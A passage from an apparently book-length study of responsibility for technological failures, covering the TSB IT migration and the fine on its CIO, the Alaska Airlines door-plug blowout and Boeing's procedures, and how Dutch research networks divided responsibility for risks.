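McGee's distraction was at least as plain as Vasquez's, but the jury still held Tesla partly responsible. This was easier because a civil jury can divide fault by percentages, whereas a criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant. Uber settled, so no jury determined its share of the fault for Herzberg's death. Even the Tesla jury assigned its 33 percent to the company as a whole, and did not have to decide which engineers or managers were responsible for how Autopilot worked.

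## The TSB computer migration and Britain's named senior managers

In the failures described so far, investigators had to work out afterwards who had been in charge of what. Since March 2016, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime has required British banks to tell their regulators in advance, in writing, which senior manager is responsible for which part of the business. In 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform and locked many of them out of their accounts. In April 2023 a regulator fined one of the bank's named managers, its former chief information officer Carlos Abarca.

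### Why the regime exists and how it works

A parliamentary commission reported in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided accountability around the time of the 2008 financial crisis by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", though it did not object to boards or delegation. Both passages appear in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The authority is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. It runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms behave.

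The most senior jobs in a bank, such as chief executive, head of finance and chair of the audit committee, count as senior management functions. The regulators must approve each person who holds one, and each holder has a statement of responsibilities listing their duties. The bank must also assign certain prescribed duties to somebody, including its handling of whistleblowers and its compliance with outsourcing rules. A management responsibilities map records all of this in one document, which should make missing or overlapping duties easy to spot. The bank itself must certify each year that less senior staff who could still do serious damage are fit for their jobs.

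A senior manager does not have to answer for everything that goes wrong in their area. The usual test is whether they took reasonable steps to make sure that their part of the business was run properly and followed the rules. The regulators consider the size and complexity of the bank, and whether the manager arranged and monitored any delegation properly. A manager can hand over the work, but still has to check on it. This is close to Dennis Thompson's standard for negligent ignorance, except that the manager's duties are on paper before anything goes wrong. (Aviation has a similar role, the accountable executive.)

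### The migration

TSB had once belonged to Lloyds Banking Group and still ran on Lloyds's computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's computing subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, would build and run the platform. They relied on 85 other suppliers, with which TSB had no direct contracts for the work.

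The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which explains why the authority fined TSB, describes a programme that was late from the start. TSB had set a migration date of November 2017 based on very little information. When it became clear that TSB would miss that date, the bank announced that it would migrate in early 2018, almost a month before its board approved a plan for doing so. An outside consultancy estimated that, at the current rate, one important set of tests would take until May 2018, or until the end of February if TSB cut some of them. The new plan assumed that TSB would finish nearly all the tests by Christmas. It also contained 15 principles for limiting risk, and TSB departed from three of them to keep to the timetable.

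TSB moved its data off Lloyds's platform over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived safely, but many customers could not use the website or the app. They telephoned or went to their branches instead, where the systems were also failing. Going back to Lloyds's platform was practically impossible. TSB took until December to return to normal and paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider* reports that the bank put the total cost at £330 million.

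### What Abarca was responsible for

Abarca had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in October 2015. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) states that he was responsible for designing and managing the migration and chaired the committee that oversaw its delivery. TSB's register of its most serious risks listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would disrupt services.

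He and another senior manager also shared responsibility for TSB's compliance with the outsourcing rules, and his part included the relationship with SABIS. The rules required TSB to check that a supplier could do the work, and to keep checking, even when the supplier had the same owner as the bank.

### The letter of readiness

Shortly before the migration, TSB asked SABIS for assurance that the new platform would perform as promised. SABIS replied to Abarca in a letter dated 5 April, which described the testing so far and said that a few tests would finish in the next week or so. SABIS wrote of those remaining tests, "we feel comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern".

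The letter also reported that three of the four most critical suppliers had confirmed they were ready. SABIS had asked for the confirmations only the day before. The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April. All but one of the four listed tasks or tests still to do, and SABIS did not pass the documents themselves to TSB at the time.

TSB's board met on 18 April to decide whether to go ahead. Its members had a 972-page memorandum that included signed statements from the bank's executives that their departments were ready. The statements were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph saying that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed to him that it "will have performed its obligations" in time. He added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." SABIS's confirmation letter was in an electronic archive of evidence but not in the board's papers, so a director who read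 only the papers could not see how much of it was a forecast.

### Why relying on it fell short

The Prudential Regulation Authority objected that the letter was partly a statement of good intentions, when TSB needed a record of work already done. Abarca knew that some tests were unfinished when SABIS wrote the letter. The tests finished on 17 April, the date of his own statement to the board, but he did not ask for an updated letter. He also did not ask for further formal assurance from the suppliers, or find out whether SABIS had questioned what they told it.

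He also had reasons to doubt SABIS. Some services, including cash machines and the mobile app, had moved to the new platform early, and all had run into problems. In October 2017 a report by Abarca and other executives found that testing had missed some defects and that recovery from failures was too slow. The same month, a report to the board warned that TSB still could not understand the risks of relying on SABIS and its suppliers. In February 2018 SABIS admitted a gap in its controls over those suppliers. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

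In his defence, the contracts with the suppliers met the regulator's standards, and TSB was in regular contact with SABIS up to the migration. The regulator replied that a good contract does not replace supervision. It concluded that his conduct was outside "the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. It did not find that he had been dishonest or had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly.

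This is a fairly demanding use of the epistemic condition, but a reasonable one. Abarca did ask whether SABIS was ready, while several people at General Motors did not ask even that much about the ignition switch. But he then treated a prediction as a result, when one more letter would have got him the result. He also met the control condition. The regulator credits him with an important part in the decision to postpone the migration in 2017, so he knew that a delay was possible and how to argue for one.

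### The two sets of fines

| Who paid | Before the discount for settling | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Abarca | £116,600 | £81,620 |
| TSB, to the Prudential Regulation Authority | £27 million | £18.9 million |
| TSB, to the Financial Conduct Authority | £42.5 million | £29.75 million |
| TSB in total | £69.5 million | £48.65 million |

TSB's fine was almost 600 times Abarca's, but his still came to about a tenth of a year's pay. The regulator set it at 15 percent of his income in the year before the migration, which was about £777,000, and then applied the 30 percent discount. A fine on TSB falls on its owner, Sabadell, and may cost the people who made the decisions nothing, while Abarca's fine was at least meant to fall on one of them.

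A fine of a tenth of a year's pay may or may not be enough to change anyone's behaviour. The regulator considered increasing it for deterrence and decided that this was unnecessary. For most senior managers, the published finding that they failed at their job is probably worse than the fine.

The regulator fined Abarca for what he had done while the regime covered him, even though he had since moved to a role outside it. City A.M.'s *TSB’s IT boss ‘kept board in dark’ ahead of tech meltdown* reported in 2019 that he had moved that March, but the regulator dates his departure from the regime to August.

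### Whether Abarca was the right person to name

There is a good case for naming Abarca, because he had accepted the duty, had the power to carry it out, and personally told the board that the letter was reliable. As with Deepwater Horizon, finding a responsible individual meant describing the failure narrowly. Abarca could answer for one paragraph, although no one could answer alone for the disruption to 1.9 million customers.

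TSB's new platform ran in two data centres, which shared the traffic. After the migration, a customer might log in through one centre and have the next request sent to the other, which had no record of the login. The customer would then see a message that the session had expired. The suppliers had set up parts of the system incorrectly, and a test with both centres running might have revealed the mistakes.

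TSB had planned that test. At a meeting on 28 February its testing committee considered using only one centre, and TSB initially decided to use both. SABIS then proposed again to test only one, because a full test would have shut down services such as cash machines for three or four hours. TSB agreed, and its technical staff reasoned that if one centre could handle the load, two would handle it easily. This was sensible reasoning about capacity, but it depended on the two centres being identical and sharing the work correctly. TSB made the decision informally, did not record it, and did not take it back to the committee. A report on the afternoon before the board met mentioned that the tests had used half the capacity, and gave this as a reason to expect better performance in real use.

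The Prudential Regulation Authority blamed TSB for this decision and traced it to the technology department, which Abarca ran. But its case against Abarca concerns only his supervision of SABIS. The regulator concluded that his failings contributed significantly to the disruption. That may be right, since a manager who had pressed SABIS for a list of completed tests might have noticed what was missing. But SABIS might also have sent him an accurate list and he might have seen nothing wrong with it, because his own department did not think the shortcut was risky.

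Other people at TSB had a large part in the failure:

- The executive committee asked the risk department to wind up its oversight on 8 April, two weeks before the migration, because its questions were taking up staff time. The department could still make observations, but apparently made none.
- The internal auditors accepted that the technology department had enough documents describing the system. Senior people in that department privately disagreed, and one of them wrote, "I'll stay quiet with audit".
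- The board did not sufficiently challenge the new timetable in October 2017. On 10 April it gave up the option of staying on a copy of Lloyds's system, although not one executive had yet signed a statement of readiness.

TSB managed risk through three lines of defence: the business departments, then the risk department, then the auditors. Under this system, a mistake by Abarca should have gone through two independent checks before it reached the board. In the last two weeks, one of those checks had largely stopped, and the other had covered only part of the testing. The regulator had also written to TSB in March and April with concerns about unfinished work, but the migration went ahead.

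The law firm Slaughter and May, which TSB hired to investigate, blamed both the board and Abarca. Williams (2019), in *TSB board ‘lacked common sense’ in lead-up to IT meltdown*, quoted its finding that the board had failed to put "certain additional common sense challenges" to the executives. The firm also found that Abarca should have reported shortcomings that he knew about but the chief executive, Paul Pester, may not have. According to Computer Weekly, it further found that Abarca had a conflict of interest because he also helped direct development at SABIS. The firm did not have all the evidence because Sabadell reportedly refused to provide documents.

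The Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) quotes Pester, who had left the bank by then, as saying that the decision to test one data centre "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board". The board also rejected some of the criticism. TSB (2019) replied that the directors had relied on extensive evidence, including the executives' statements and suppliers' assurances, and that all of it had pointed to readiness.

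This reply shows a weakness in naming one person for each duty. Because Abarca was responsible for SABIS, the other executives and the directors took his word about it. He relied on SABIS's word, and SABIS relied on its suppliers'. NASA and Thiokol had also treated each other's confidence as evidence on the night before the Challenger launch. The regulator warned TSB about concentrating expertise in a single individual, but a system of named managers can easily encourage this, since colleagues may feel that the matter is no longer their responsibility.

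Abarca was therefore a right person to name, but not the only one. The regulator could have looked at others under the regime, because TSB's responsibilities map gave every member of the executive committee duties in the migration, and the chairs of a bank's board and of its risk and audit committees are also senior managers. The notices do not explain why the regulator fined only Abarca. The most likely reason is that his failure was the easiest to prove, because he had put it in writing. If so, managers who sign clear statements run a greater risk than those who decide things informally and leave no record, even though the regime needs managers to put clear statements on record.

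### Evidence that the regime changes behaviour

In its 2020 evaluation, the Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed a sample of 140 firms and some of their senior managers. Among those who answered, 94 percent of 117 senior managers and 96 percent of 119 firms thought the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. In a separate survey, around 70 percent of the authority's own supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. Interviews with bankers and their advisers suggested that people were nervous about the regime at first but grew used to it.

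These figures are weak evidence. The firms were answering their own regulator about rules they had spent money on and had to follow. The authority acknowledged this problem and advised caution. The question was also about behaviour in general, so a manager could truthfully answer yes after seeing colleagues keep better notes, and a TSB executive might well have done so in March 2018, the month before the migration failed.

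The authority also cited an independent survey of bank employees by the Banking Standards Board. In 2016, 58 percent agreed that senior leaders in their organization took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, and by 2019 this had risen to 66 percent. This is better evidence, because employees have less reason to flatter the regulator. But the survey covered a growing range of staff, and memories of the financial crisis were fading, so the regime may not have caused the rise.

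A more convincing test would compare firms under the regime with similar firms outside it. This is possible in principle because banks joined in 2016, while most of the smaller financial firms regulated only by the Financial Conduct Authority joined in December 2019. If misconduct or serious computer failures fell at the banks between those dates but not at the other firms, a general change in attitudes would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison would still need care because the two groups do very different business.

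The enforcement record is also inconclusive. The authority opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and the end of 2020, when 16 were still open. Most of the finished cases concerned older rules. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years the authority received 16 such reports about senior managers, who as a group held about 7,850 approved positions. It had never formally refused an application for one of these positions, although firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September 2020, some perhaps to avoid a refusal.

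These numbers could be low because the threat of punishment made managers careful, or because firms rarely reported misconduct and the regulators rarely pursued it. The authority itself thought the number of reports looked modest. Cases are also slow. Abarca was fined five years after the migration.

### Objections to the regime

Some critics fear that managers will respond by producing paperwork to protect themselves. TSB already had plenty, including the 972-page memorandum, a grid of questions for every department, an archive of supporting evidence, and more than 40 reports from consultants. It also had SABIS's letter, which a nervous manager would want on file. The best reply to the critics is that the letter did not protect Abarca. The regulator fined him because he had relied on it without checking its claims. A manager who understands the case will ask to see test results, though a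 less thoughtful one may just ask for more paperwork.

Another worry is that good candidates will refuse the jobs. Most firms told the authority that they could still recruit suitable people, but some had difficulty attracting specialists in information technology, who were in demand everywhere and often did not know the regime. This difficulty matters after TSB, where few people outside the technology department could judge its work. Some of those interviewed also thought that firms might avoid risk by replacing each manager with someone similar. The authority found too little data to confirm or dismiss the effect on candidates from outside the industry. It pointed out that managers are only required to take reasonable steps, so a competent manager should have little to fear from an honest mistake. This would reassure more people if there were enough published cases to show which steps count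 as reasonable.

Critics also complain that enforcement is weak, but a harsher regime would frighten off more candidates. The authority replies that it mainly uses the regime for supervision. When it finds a problem at a bank, it asks which senior manager will fix it, and increasingly puts the question in writing. Sam Woods, who heads the authority, described this in 2018 as asking who is "on the hook". This seems to be a real benefit that figures for fines don't measure. At General Motors, a committee could discuss the ignition switch without anybody becoming responsible for it, which would have been harder if a regulator had insisted on a name.

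Pay cuts could make the threat more credible between enforcement cases. Banks can withhold or take back bonuses, and between 2014 and 2018 firms reported nearly 400 events that led them to cut someone's variable pay. But the rules allowing this are older than the regime, and the authority could not show that the regime had made cuts larger or more frequent. Australia's version for banks, which began in 2018, itself required them to defer part of an accountable executive's bonus. Ireland was still preparing its version at the time of the British evaluation and brought it into force in 2024.

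### Reasonable steps and automated decisions

The same standard applies when a bank leaves decisions to software. The authority has issued guidance on managers' responsibilities for automated trading, but in 2020 it preferred to fit new risks into the existing list of duties where it could, so the list would not keep growing.

The TSB case gives some idea of what this would require. Suppose a bank buys an artificial intelligence system that decides who gets a loan, and the seller built it on another company's model. The manager in charge cannot review every decision and may be unable to explain a particular refusal. By the reasoning in Abarca's case, the seller's assurance that the system is fair would not be enough. The manager would need to see the results of finished tests, run under the conditions in which the bank will use the system, and find out what the seller knows about the underlying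 model. They would also have to re-examine the system if early customers had problems.

A manager can take all of these steps, so the control condition allows the regime to require them. They would not catch every fault. If the system still treated some applicants unfairly in a way that no reasonable test could have revealed, the manager would have met the standard and no individual would be to blame under the regime, though the bank would still have to correct the decisions.

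## The missing door bolts and aviation's accountable executive

Carlos Abarca had given TSB's board a written assurance, so the regulator knew whom to ask. Investigators had no such document after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet on 5 January 2024. Somebody at a Boeing factory had removed the four bolts that held the panel in place, and somebody had put the panel back without them. Nobody had filled in the form that should have recorded the work.

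The aircraft was a 737-9, one of the 737 MAX family, and Boeing had delivered it about three months earlier. Six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon, it lost a door plug, a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. The hole was about five feet high. One passenger feared her 15-year-old son had gone through it, but he had moved to another seat. The pilots landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries.

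Any one of the four bolts could have prevented the blowout, according to Michigan Public (2025). Without them, the plug crept upwards over 154 earlier flights, as the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing led to Alaska Airlines door plug flying off mid-flight* reported.

### Five damaged rivets

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the missing bolts to a small repair. On 1 September 2023, the day after the fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, Boeing staff found five damaged rivets beside the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which had built the fuselage, kept mechanics at Renton to correct such faults. One of them recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but a Boeing inspector found them "just painted over". Spirit said the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another. Spirit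 then argued that the damage was acceptable, and Boeing disagreed.

To replace the rivets, someone had to remove the bolts and open the plug. Only Boeing's door team was allowed to do this. Boeing's procedure also required a removal record in the factory's computer system. The record would have listed the steps for restoring the plug and required an inspector to check the result.

Managers had discussed the removal record the day before the plug was opened. An entry in a tracking log for 17 September noted that if the job needed a removal record, someone had to write it first. The next morning's entry reads "door is being opened by mechanic". The Spokesman-Review reported that the managers thought a record was needed only if the plug came off completely. Opening the plug was enough to require one, and Boeing had told employees eight weeks earlier to document partial removals too.

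| September 2023 | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 18th, before 11 a.m. | Someone removed the bolts and opened the plug | Unknown |
| 18th, second shift | A team lead who needed to move a stand found the plug lying open on it, and strapped the plug up | Known, because he told investigators |
| 19th, between about 5:10 and 6:40 p.m. | Someone closed the plug without the bolts | Unknown; nobody from the door team was on duty |
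| 20th | An inspector signed off the area after checking the paperwork for the rivets, with wall panels already covering the plug | Known |

At about 6:39 p.m. on the 19th, Boeing employees discussing how to refit the cabin interior shared a photograph of the closed plug. It shows three of the four bolt positions, and all three are empty.

The one door team member who regularly opened plugs was on leave on both days. A door team lead told investigators that his manager had asked him to open a "mid door". He said he had replied that a plug would need special tools, which he did not have. The manager wrote that he did not remember making the request. Twenty-four members of the door team and others at Boeing and Spirit gave statements, and none said they knew who had opened or closed the plug. Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days.

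In June 2024 Boeing's head of quality told journalists that the "move crew", who prepare aircraft to leave the factory, had closed the plug. At a hearing that August she agreed that the interviews did not identify anyone. She had publicly blamed a group of factory workers for the mistake on evidence that did not support the claim.

At least one person removed the bolts and at least one person closed the plug, so this is not a responsibility gap in the strict sense. If investigators knew their names, they could ask what each of them had understood. Following Dennis Thompson's advice to describe the failure narrowly identifies two definite acts here, but not the people who performed them. A removal record would have given an inspector the task of checking the plug, and probably given investigators a name.

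### Where the NTSB placed the cause

The NTSB named as the probable cause Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight workers needed to follow the removal procedure consistently. It listed the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor.

Plenty of evidence suggests that the procedure was bad. It was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases in which workers needed a record. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years. Newer members of the door team learned by following a colleague around, and Boeing kept no list of the tasks they had to master. One executive estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to between 25 and 30 percent in a decade.

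A bad procedure is a less certain explanation for this particular omission. Boeing found 62 occasions since 2018 when workers opened or removed a plug and made the proper record. That count shows only that some people followed the procedure, since it would not include undocumented openings. All five door team members the NTSB interviewed had created removal records before, and even the least experienced understood that removing hardware generally required one. The NTSB conceded that without knowing who opened the plug, it could not tell whether that person had enough training to understand why the record mattered. Its finding is therefore mainly about why such a mistake was likely. We cannot tell whether the person who made it was confused, careless or following an instruction.

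### The accountable executive

After the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Congress required manufacturers such as Boeing to adopt a safety management system. This is a formal process in which a company looks for hazards, decides what to do about them, and checks that its measures work. The rules are in Part 5 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, set out in the eCFR's *Safety Management Systems* (2025). They require each company to identify an accountable executive, who must:

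- have final authority over the operations that the company's certificate covers;
- control the money and the staff those operations need;
- keep "ultimate responsibility" for their safety performance.

The accountable executive signs the company's safety policy, makes sure the system works, regularly reviews safety performance and orders corrections. Other managers do most of the daily work of finding hazards and monitoring risks on the executive's behalf, but the executive remains accountable for the results. Part 5 puts one person in charge of the whole operation, whereas British banks divide named responsibilities among several senior managers.

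Control over money and staff is the most useful part of this definition. A factory safety manager whose request for better training is refused can plead a lack of control, much like the director of national intelligence in Thompson's example. An accountable executive controls the training budget and so cannot use that defense.

Part 5 is less useful once something has gone wrong, because it sets no personal penalty for the executive and no test, like the British "reasonable steps", of whether they did enough. "Ultimate responsibility" could easily become the sort of ritual that Thompson distrusted. The rules on records give some protection against this. A company must keep the results of its safety checks for at least five years, so an investigator can compare what the company had found with what the executive did about it.

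The FAA has required airlines to have safety management systems since 2015. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to manufacturers, charter operators and air tours, partly to bring American rules closer to Annex 19 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the international standard for safety management. The FAA noted that fewer countries had such rules for companies that design and build aircraft, though the European Union, Japan and New Zealand did.

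Under the text in force in August 2025, companies that already held both a design and a production certificate for the same product had to submit a plan by 28 November 2024 and must have a working system by 28 May 2027. Existing charter and air tour operators have the same 2027 deadline. Airlines had to update their systems by 28 May 2025. None of these duties applied to Boeing as a manufacturer when its workers closed the plug in 2023.

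Boeing had a voluntary safety management system, which it had agreed to create in a 2015 settlement with the FAA. The system began operating in June 2021 but had not fully reached the 737 production line by the time of the accident. The NTSB asked 15 production staff and managers about it, and none could say what a safety management system was. The FAA inspectors whom the NTSB interviewed had no training in overseeing one.

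### Why aviation protects honest mistakes

A safety management system depends on people reporting hazards, including those they create. Boeing's voluntary policy therefore promised a just culture, in which a company does not punish honest mistakes but still punishes reckless or intentional misconduct. The NTSB quotes James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, describing such a culture as "an atmosphere of trust" in which people are encouraged to provide safety information.

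The case for this is practical, because the person who skipped a step may be the only one who knows about it, and a missing record is especially hard for others to notice. Nobody discovered that the plug had no removal record until the plug came off in flight. If the worker who closed it had mentioned the skipped step the next morning, someone could have fitted the bolts in time. Punishing people for such admissions discourages later ones and does little to prevent forgetting, since people do not choose to forget.

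Part 5 requires a confidential system for reporting hazards and mistakes "without concern of reprisal". It also requires each company to write its own policy defining unacceptable behaviour and the conditions for discipline. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so it depends on what the person knew rather than how bad the outcome was.

Suppose a worker pushed the plug shut to keep out the rain, believing that the door team would finish the job in the morning. That would be an honest mistake, although he should have told someone. If he knew that the bolts were missing and that nobody was coming back to fit them, but kept quiet to avoid delaying the aircraft, he was reckless. The plug would look the same in the photograph either way, so Boeing could only tell the two cases apart by finding out what he knew. He is unlikely to tell the company what he knew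 if he expects to lose his job in both cases.

The NTSB also describes just culture as treating mistakes as the result of "faulty systems" and learning from them instead of blaming individuals. This goes further than Reason's version and is harder to defend, because if every mistake is the system's fault, there is no reason to distinguish the worker who meant to come back from the one who hid what he had done.

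### Fear of blame

There is some evidence that fear of blame kept people at Renton quiet. The door team lead did not trust Boeing's reporting system to keep him anonymous, and felt he had faced reprisals after the accident as the company tried to find out who had opened the plug. A manager said he had some fear of reprisal for reporting problems. In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had called for after the 737 MAX crashes reported similar doubts among the employees it interviewed, though it was studying the Boeing staff who act for the FAA, not the factory. The NTSB thought such a climate would discourage anyone who knew more about the plug from saying so.

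In other interviews, however, most production staff said they were comfortable raising concerns with their managers, and none said that anyone had pressured them to do work beyond their abilities. The team lead who had strapped up the plug described what he had done, although he may have had little to fear. Perhaps nobody was hiding anything. Most of the witnesses were recalling an ordinary working day several months earlier, and the person who pushed the plug shut may not have known that it mattered.

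The NTSB wanted better evidence, so it prepared a survey of Boeing's safety culture to begin on 1 October 2024. The factory workers went on strike about two weeks before that date and stayed out for seven weeks. The NTSB cancelled the survey because it decided that answers collected after the strike would not describe the factory as it was in September 2023. It concluded that it could not assess whether the safety culture had contributed to the accident.

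### Reports that changed little

Fortune (2024) quoted a door crew member from the investigation's documents who called Boeing's safety culture "garbage" and said, "Nobody's accountable."

The history of the removal procedure partly supports him. From 2018 to 2023, it came up in 16 compliance cases between Boeing and the FAA. Boeing disclosed nine of them, and the FAA handled the other seven as "compliance actions", its method for correcting unintentional violations without penalties. The FAA also waives penalties for violations that a company promptly discloses, if the company fixes the problem and prevents it from recurring. Employees get much the same terms under just culture.

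The bargain worked to the extent that companies and employees did report the problem. Boeing's staff also filed 35 internal reports about the procedure between January 2019 and April 2024. But the problem kept recurring, and each time Boeing proposed a correction, such as a new revision or another reminder, the FAA accepted it. The FAA also usually destroyed its enforcement records after five years, and its planning tools did not reliably identify repeat violations, which made it hard for the agency to notice that Boeing was not keeping its side of the bargain.

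Penalties might not have worked better. The 2015 settlement resolved allegations from 13 FAA enforcement investigations, and the safety management system it required was still unfinished on the 737 line eight years later.

People who report mistakes should still be protected, because the reports in this case were accurate and useful. The managers who received them do not necessarily deserve the same protection. When a mechanic admits to forgetting a form, the company has been warned. If an executive reads several such warnings and approves another reminder, it is fair to ask for the reasons behind that decision. A company can be lenient with the mechanic and strict with the executive without discouraging factory workers from reporting mistakes.

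### Whether a named executive would have helped

An accountable executive could not have seen that one plug lacked its bolts on a Tuesday evening in September, but could have made the mistake less likely by paying for better training, simplifying the procedure or slowing production until the new workers were ready.

To do any of this, the executive would have had to know about the problem, and Boeing's senior leaders already did. In June 2023, three months before anyone opened the plug, Boeing began a formal risk assessment called "Removals" because of recurring trouble with the procedure. The assessment was still unfinished when the plug blew out. The voluntary system had identified the right hazard but moved too slowly. A named executive might have set a deadline, but one who regarded the assessment as routine might have let it run, as NASA's managers did with the redesign of the O-rings.

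Part 5 would have added some outside pressure. It now requires manufacturers to send the FAA a summary of their confidential employee reports every six months, which might have shown the agency how often workers complained about removals. Manufacturers must also identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. Still, NTSB board member Michael Graham wrote that he doubted Boeing's systems at the time could have caught this kind of error even if someone had documented the removal properly.

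Naming an executive would more clearly have helped after the accident. Investigators could have asked one person why a procedure with ten years of known problems was still in use, and why Boeing had hired so many inexperienced workers without assessing the risk. The NTSB attributes these failures to "Boeing". According to KUOW, the chief executive, Dave Calhoun, announced after the accident that he would step down, and the company replaced the top managers at Renton. But the NTSB made no finding about what Calhoun or these managers had personally failed to do.

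The missing assignment was much lower down in the company. On 17 September managers wrote that a removal might need a record, but the log does not show who was to find out or write it. The inspector who later signed off the area told investigators that when Boeing ordered the rivet repair, it should have assigned an inspector to check whether the job needed a removal record. With one question to answer about one aircraft, that person would have had a much better chance of making sure the bolts were put back than an executive responsible for the whole company.

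Boeing has since rewritten the procedure and introduced documented training for new members of the door team, who must perform the tasks on their list ten times under supervision. That may be difficult for rare jobs such as opening or removing a door plug, which workers at Renton recorded only 24 times in about five years.

A physical change to the plug would depend less on workers' training and memory. Boeing and Spirit have designed devices that hold the plug down even without its bolts, and workers can't fit the wall panel until the devices are engaged. Cords would also keep removed bolts hanging in plain view. In May 2025, Boeing expected to install the new design on new aircraft in 2026, once the FAA had certified it. Older aircraft will need a retrofit, which the NTSB has asked the FAA to require.

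## Dividing responsibility in Dutch research networks

Boeing could have told one of its inspectors to find out whether the rivet repair needed a removal record. In a research network, nobody has that kind of authority over everyone involved. Universities, companies and future users develop a technology together, but each answers to its own management. Rules like those that made TSB name its responsible managers apply only inside a single firm. When no partner is clearly responsible for a risk, the partners have to notice it themselves and agree on who will deal with it.

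Philosophers at Delft University of Technology followed two Dutch research networks, one developing a new kind of sewage treatment and the other a sensor system for monitoring patients at home. They used a method called ethical parallel research, in which ethicists attend a project's meetings and interview its engineers while the design can still change.

### The emissions that belonged to someone else

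Ordinary sewage plants take up a lot of land, partly because their sludge settles slowly in separate tanks. Biotechnologists at Delft hoped to do the whole treatment in one reactor by using dense granules of sludge that sink quickly. Tests in a three-litre laboratory model succeeded, and the next step was a pilot plant 500 times larger. A Dutch foundation for water research invested in the pilot plant, a local water board operated it, and an engineering consultancy was in charge of the research there. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, identifies the consultancy as DHV and the technology as Nereda.

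The larger plant relied partly on unproven assumptions about the microbiology. *A Network Approach for Distinguishing Ethical Issues in Research and Development* (Zwart, Van de Poel and colleagues, 2006) examines how the partners handled such uncertainties. The researchers interviewed participants, read documents, sat in on technical meetings and held an electronic brainstorming session about risks and responsibilities.

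Doorn's doctoral thesis, *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (2011), describes how nobody was dealing with the risk of "secondary emissions", unwanted substances in the treated water that the law does not yet regulate. The future users thought the research phase should deal with them, while most of the researchers assigned them to a phase other than their own. Both groups expected the emissions to be negligible because the biological processes seemed similar to those in ordinary treatment plants, but nobody had shown that they were.

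The stages of the project may have made it easier to treat problems as someone else's responsibility. The laboratory model treated artificial wastewater and emptied it into the sewer. Only the full-size plant would take in all kinds of sewage and discharge the treated water into the environment. A researcher could therefore see emissions as a problem for whoever ran the final plant, while a plant operator could leave an open question about microbiology to researchers. Each was partly right, because the question needed laboratory research and any harm would come from the plant.

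When the ethicists asked who was morally responsible for these emissions, some participants named the laboratory researchers, some the operators of the pilot plant and some the users. Others said that nobody was, because new technology always brings risks. The participants did agree that the water boards would be legally liable if something went wrong. This settled who would pay for any damage, but it did not make anyone responsible for investigating whether the emissions would cause it.

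This was a forward-looking responsibility gap, and it was fairly easy to close. After the ethicists raised the issue, the consultancy and the university applied for and received money to study the emissions. The ethicists had claimed only that nobody knew whether the emissions were dangerous.

### Three reasons for giving someone a task

Doorn distinguishes three rationales for assigning responsibility: what people deserve, the rights of possible victims, and good consequences. Which party is responsible for the secondary emissions depends on the rationale used.

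| Rationale | What it asks | Who would be responsible for the emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | Who would deserve blame for any harm? | Possibly nobody |
| Rights | Who must compensate the victims, and did the people at risk consent? | The water boards that use the technology |
| Consequences | Who is best able to prevent the harm? | The biotechnology laboratory, if it has the money |

The first rationale uses roughly the same conditions for blame as Dennis Thompson's. The users would have caused the harm, but the researchers should have supplied the missing knowledge, so perhaps no single party would meet every condition. This rationale can still create duties in advance, because people must take reasonable care. Doorn suggests judging reasonable care by what independent experts would have foreseen. Some researchers in neighbouring fields had concerns about the technology, which suggests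 that the network as a whole was not careful enough, but it had never settled which partner was responsible for taking that care.

On the second rationale, people have a right to be safe from the consequences of what others do. Anyone who harms them must pay compensation, even if the harm was not their fault, and nobody may expose them to a risk without their informed consent. This is good for people living near a new plant, but a water board facing unlimited liability might refuse to try anything new, and if every resident had a veto, hardly any plant would be built. Doorn also objects that compensation gives engineers little reason to improve the design, though she concedes that insurers may charge more for a bad one.

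The third rationale assigns a task to whoever has the knowledge, power and resources to do it well. Doorn thinks this suits engineers best, because they are used to asking how to fix a problem rather than whose fault it is. It also gives the most useful answer about the emissions, since the biotechnologists knew how to investigate them. But it gives little weight to whether the people given the tasks have good reason to object.

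### Fair divisions and effective ones

A division of responsibility is effective if every important issue is assigned to somebody with the means to deal with it. It is fair if the people given the tasks, and the people who would be harmed if the tasks were neglected, can accept it as justified. These aims conflict when the party best able to deal with a risk did not create it and will not profit from it. A university researcher might reasonably refuse to spend a year studying emissions from plants that a consultancy hopes to sell. In the sewage project, the extra funding largely removed this conflict because the laboratory did not have to give up other work.

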